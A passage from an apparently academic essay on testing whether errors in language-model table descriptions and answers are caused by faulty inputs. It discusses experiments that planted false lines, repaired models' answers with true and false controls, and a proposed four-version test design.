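| DeVore, corrected | Who won the primary | Yes | Name Fiorina |
| Sanjō, corrected | His rank by lifespan | No | Give his age without ranking him |

When an input is sufficient, an error means that the model failed to use information it had, even if a bad layout made this difficult. When an input is insufficient, the model's mistake was to make the statement at all. Correcting the input can remove either kind of error, so someone has to inspect the original input to tell which kind it was.

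Correct statements need the same scrutiny. On three larger sets of questions, Joren and colleagues report that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the supporting text was insufficient. Some answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. A model that guesses the winner of a two-candidate election will be right about half the time, so one wrong winner that becomes right after a correction is weak evidence that the model read the new table correctly. The change in Norton's share from 7.54% to exactly 90% is much harder to attribute to luck.

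### The same false line in different models

Sadi and colleagues tested directly whether the same fault has the same effect in different models. They compared two families of small language models, Pythia and Mamba, trained on the same text. Pythia uses attention, which lets a model draw directly on any earlier word in its input. Mamba, a state-space model, instead carries forward a compressed running record of the input.

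The researchers took 111 facts, mostly familiar ones such as the capital of Australia, and wrote a false version of each. They placed the false line ("The capital of Australia is Sydney") at the beginning, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines, among unrelated true statements. This gave each model 666 items. The numbers of items on which the models repeated the falsehood were:

| Pythia size / Mamba size | Pythia | Mamba |
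|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the false line 97.6% of the time and Mamba 85.0%. On 90 items only Pythia repeated it, and on 6 only Mamba did. The researchers did not interpret the results from a pair of smaller models because those models often failed to read even a true line.

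Mamba might have repeated fewer of the false lines because it could not extract information from them or because it had learned more facts. Sadi and colleagues tested the first explanation with true lines about facts the model had not learned. The largest Mamba model reported 7 of 8 such facts correctly from the longer texts. They tested the second explanation by comparing the largest Pythia and Mamba models on only the facts that both had answered correctly without any text. With the longer texts, Pythia still repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items and Mamba on 210.

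Both models answered these questions correctly when the false line was absent. Most of each model's false answers therefore probably would not have occurred without the line, although the questions without text also lacked the surrounding lines and the instructions. But the line was not enough to cause an error by itself, because Mamba often gave the true answer despite receiving it. A correction test on Pythia alone would have shown that removing the false line eliminated nearly all the errors, which would have made the model's contribution easy to overlook.

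The experiment also shows that whether we blame the model or its input depends heavily on the standard we use. The prompt told the models to answer "using ONLY what the text says" and asked for Australia's capital according to the text. Sydney was the right answer under that instruction, so Pythia did the task better. Sadi and colleagues treat a repeated falsehood as an input defect that became an output error, which is correct if the standard is the real world. A publisher who wants a faithful description of a table would usually prefer Pythia's behaviour, but one who worries about false tables might prefer Mamba's.

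The two families differ in more than their use of attention, and Mamba's results vary erratically with model size. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models respond differently to the same fault than that attention causes the difference. All the models in the matched pairs were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

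### When a wrong repair works as well as the right one

In their second experiment, Sadi and colleagues repaired errors in models' own answers. They put 200 questions about obscure facts to three models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-OSS-120B. From the 600 answers, they kept 111 that stated a wrong fact and then built on it.

One question was who had developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where the lamp had supposedly been demonstrated. The researchers cut the answer off at the wrong name, inserted the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and let the model continue. In a control version, they inserted a plausible but wrong name, "Shoichi Tanaka". They also asked each question again on its own.

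With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, although the answers were about as long as before. A natural interpretation is that the models had learned the correct facts, but their first mistake led them to produce more false claims that supported it.

The controls do not support that conclusion. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both versions, 45.4% contained a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). When the researchers asked each question by itself, the models answered only 2 of 111 correctly.

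The published counts are compatible with anything from a 5-point advantage for the correct fact to an 18-point advantage for the wrong one, so the p-value of 0.38 does not prove that truth made no difference. But the counts rule out truth as the source of most of the 44-point improvement.

Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers chose the answers. They kept only answers that built on the first mistake. Nearly all of these contained a later error, so almost any new continuation had room to improve. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some later claims may have been separate inventions that happened to appear less often after a new beginning. The T5 election experiment has the same weakness because it reran only sentences with errors.

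For correction tests, the warning applies to the third premise. A repair changes the input's content as well as its accuracy, and an error may disappear because of either change. Comparing only the original and repaired versions cannot show which change was responsible.

The result does not mean that a false table cell would work as well as a true one. The researchers edited an answer the model had already begun and counted errors in the claims that followed. In a correction test, the repaired cell is part of the input, and the model is supposed to report it. If the table falsely gave Norton 61%, a faithful description would repeat the error. The 22.38% that Llama 2 invented for her opponent might still disappear, as it did with the true figure. That would support the explanation that a gap in the table had prompted the guess, because even a false value would have been enough to prevent it.

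In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the inference that this experiment gives reason to doubt. They studied an AI agent that answered 346 questions about proteins and got 141 wrong. Other agents looked for false claims in its reasoning, replaced them with corrections and let it continue from there. If the final answer became right, as it did in 65 of the 141 cases, the researchers certified the replaced claims as the root cause.

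Their published method includes no control in which a different false claim replaces the original one. It also allows repeated attempts with different sets of claims until an edit works or the budget runs out. If an irrelevant edit had a 10% chance of leading to the right answer, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 41% of the time. The actual chance could be much lower, and some of the 65 repairs probably did remove the real cause, but the method cannot identify which ones.

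### Building a stronger test

A better test would compare at least four versions of each input. For the Norton example, they could be:

| Version | Cells added to the original input | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Whether the error recurs |
| Corrected | Norton's party and 90.00 | Whether the repair removes the error |
| False value | Norton's party and 61.00 | Whether the model reads the new cell |
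| Control edit | Simonds's vote total, 11,306 | Whether adding any cell removes the error |

The control edit should resemble the repair as closely as possible without fixing the fault. If the repair adds a cell, the control adds one that does not settle the disputed point, and if the repair rearranges the table, the control rearranges it but leaves the suspected problem in place. The number of errors that vanish after the control edit is a baseline to subtract from the repair's total. If the repair removes 70 of 100 errors and the control removes 15, the estimated effect of the repair is 55 errors.

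Control edits matter most when there is only one alternative to the wrong answer. If a model names the wrong winner of a two-candidate race, any change to the input that makes it switch candidates will correct the error. An irrelevant edit could therefore easily appear to help with verbs such as "won" and "defeated", where T5 made most of its errors.

All versions of a table need the same prompt, but Zhang and colleagues used different notices in their experiment on damaged tables. The original tables came with no notice, while the repaired ones came with a statement that reviewers had fixed every relevant error and that the model should treat the table as final. That wording may have contributed to the improvement. A run on the repaired tables with no notice would have isolated the effect of the repairs. The experiment also included an intermediate step, in which markers identified the faulty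 cells without repairing them. With code, this raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, a gain that could have been due to chance. Repairing the marked cells added another 39 to 59 points, far more than a change of notice is likely to explain.

The sample should include inputs that the model originally described correctly. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model read five shuffled copies of each table before answering, instead of reading the same copy five times. This turned 39 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones. Rerunning only the 123 answers that had been wrong would have suggested that shuffling fixed 32% of them. Across all 313 answers, the net gain was 13, or about 4 percentage points, which might have been due to chance.

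Repeated runs address the fifth premise. Suppose a model makes an error in 60 of 100 runs with the original table and 20 of 100 with the corrected one. At most 20 of the original 60 errors would have happened anyway, so the fault in the table was a but-for cause of at least two-thirds of them. A single pair of runs could not support this estimate. When a model's settings remove most of the randomness, repeating an identical request adds little information, and trying several different control edits is more informative. Whatever the settings, ten runs on one table are not equivalent to runs on ten tables. Zhang and colleagues grouped results from the same source table when they estimated their margins of error.

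Annotators should not know which version of the table produced a text. When Sadi and colleagues scored the replaced facts this way, both annotators' scores led to the same conclusions. Blind scoring takes more planning with tables, because a visibly repaired table would reveal the version. To avoid this, annotators can check the original, corrected and control texts against the same complete and accurate table. For the false-value version, a text search can show whether the model wrote 61, 90 or something else.

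Researchers also need to set the rules for counting before anyone reads the texts. Sadi and colleagues fixed their hypotheses in advance and required a drop of at least 20 percentage points to confirm the main one. They reported six departures from the plan, including a programming mistake that had left 21 of the 111 answers out of a first analysis. They treated refusals as missing data, not as error-free answers. For table descriptions, the equivalent is to record omissions of the disputed fact separately.

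Finally, the test needs more than one model, with separate results for each. An average over Pythia and Mamba would have hidden the difference that made the first experiment informative. The inputs must also be hard enough for the models to perform differently. In a pilot with easier facts and only short texts, both 2.8-billion-parameter models repeated the false line on all 72 items.

The possible outcomes permit different conclusions:

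| Outcome | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The correction removes the error in most runs, but the control edit does not | The fault was a cause of the error for this model and prompt |
| The correction and the control edit remove the error equally often | The test provides no evidence that the fault caused the error |
| The model reports the false value from the altered cell | The model takes this fact from the table |
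| The model writes the true value although the table gives a false one | The model recalls this fact, so a correct text does not prove that it read the table |
| The error disappears because the model omits the disputed fact | The correction prevented a false statement but did not help the model convey the fact |
| The error remains after the correction | This repair was not enough, and the cause may be the model, its training or another fault in the input |
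| A text without errors gains one after the correction | The correction may have introduced a fault, or the model may be unstable |
| One model makes the error with the original input and another does not | The fault was not sufficient, and differences between the models matter |
| The model makes a false statement on a point where the input is insufficient | The model contributed to the error, even if adding the missing information removes it |

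The work is manageable for single-sentence descriptions. Running four versions of each of 50 tables three times on each of two models would produce 1,200 texts. Two of the annotators in the election study each took about three hours to mark 60 texts. At that rate, one person could mark all 1,200 in about 60 hours. If that is too much, it would be better to use fewer tables than to drop the control edits.
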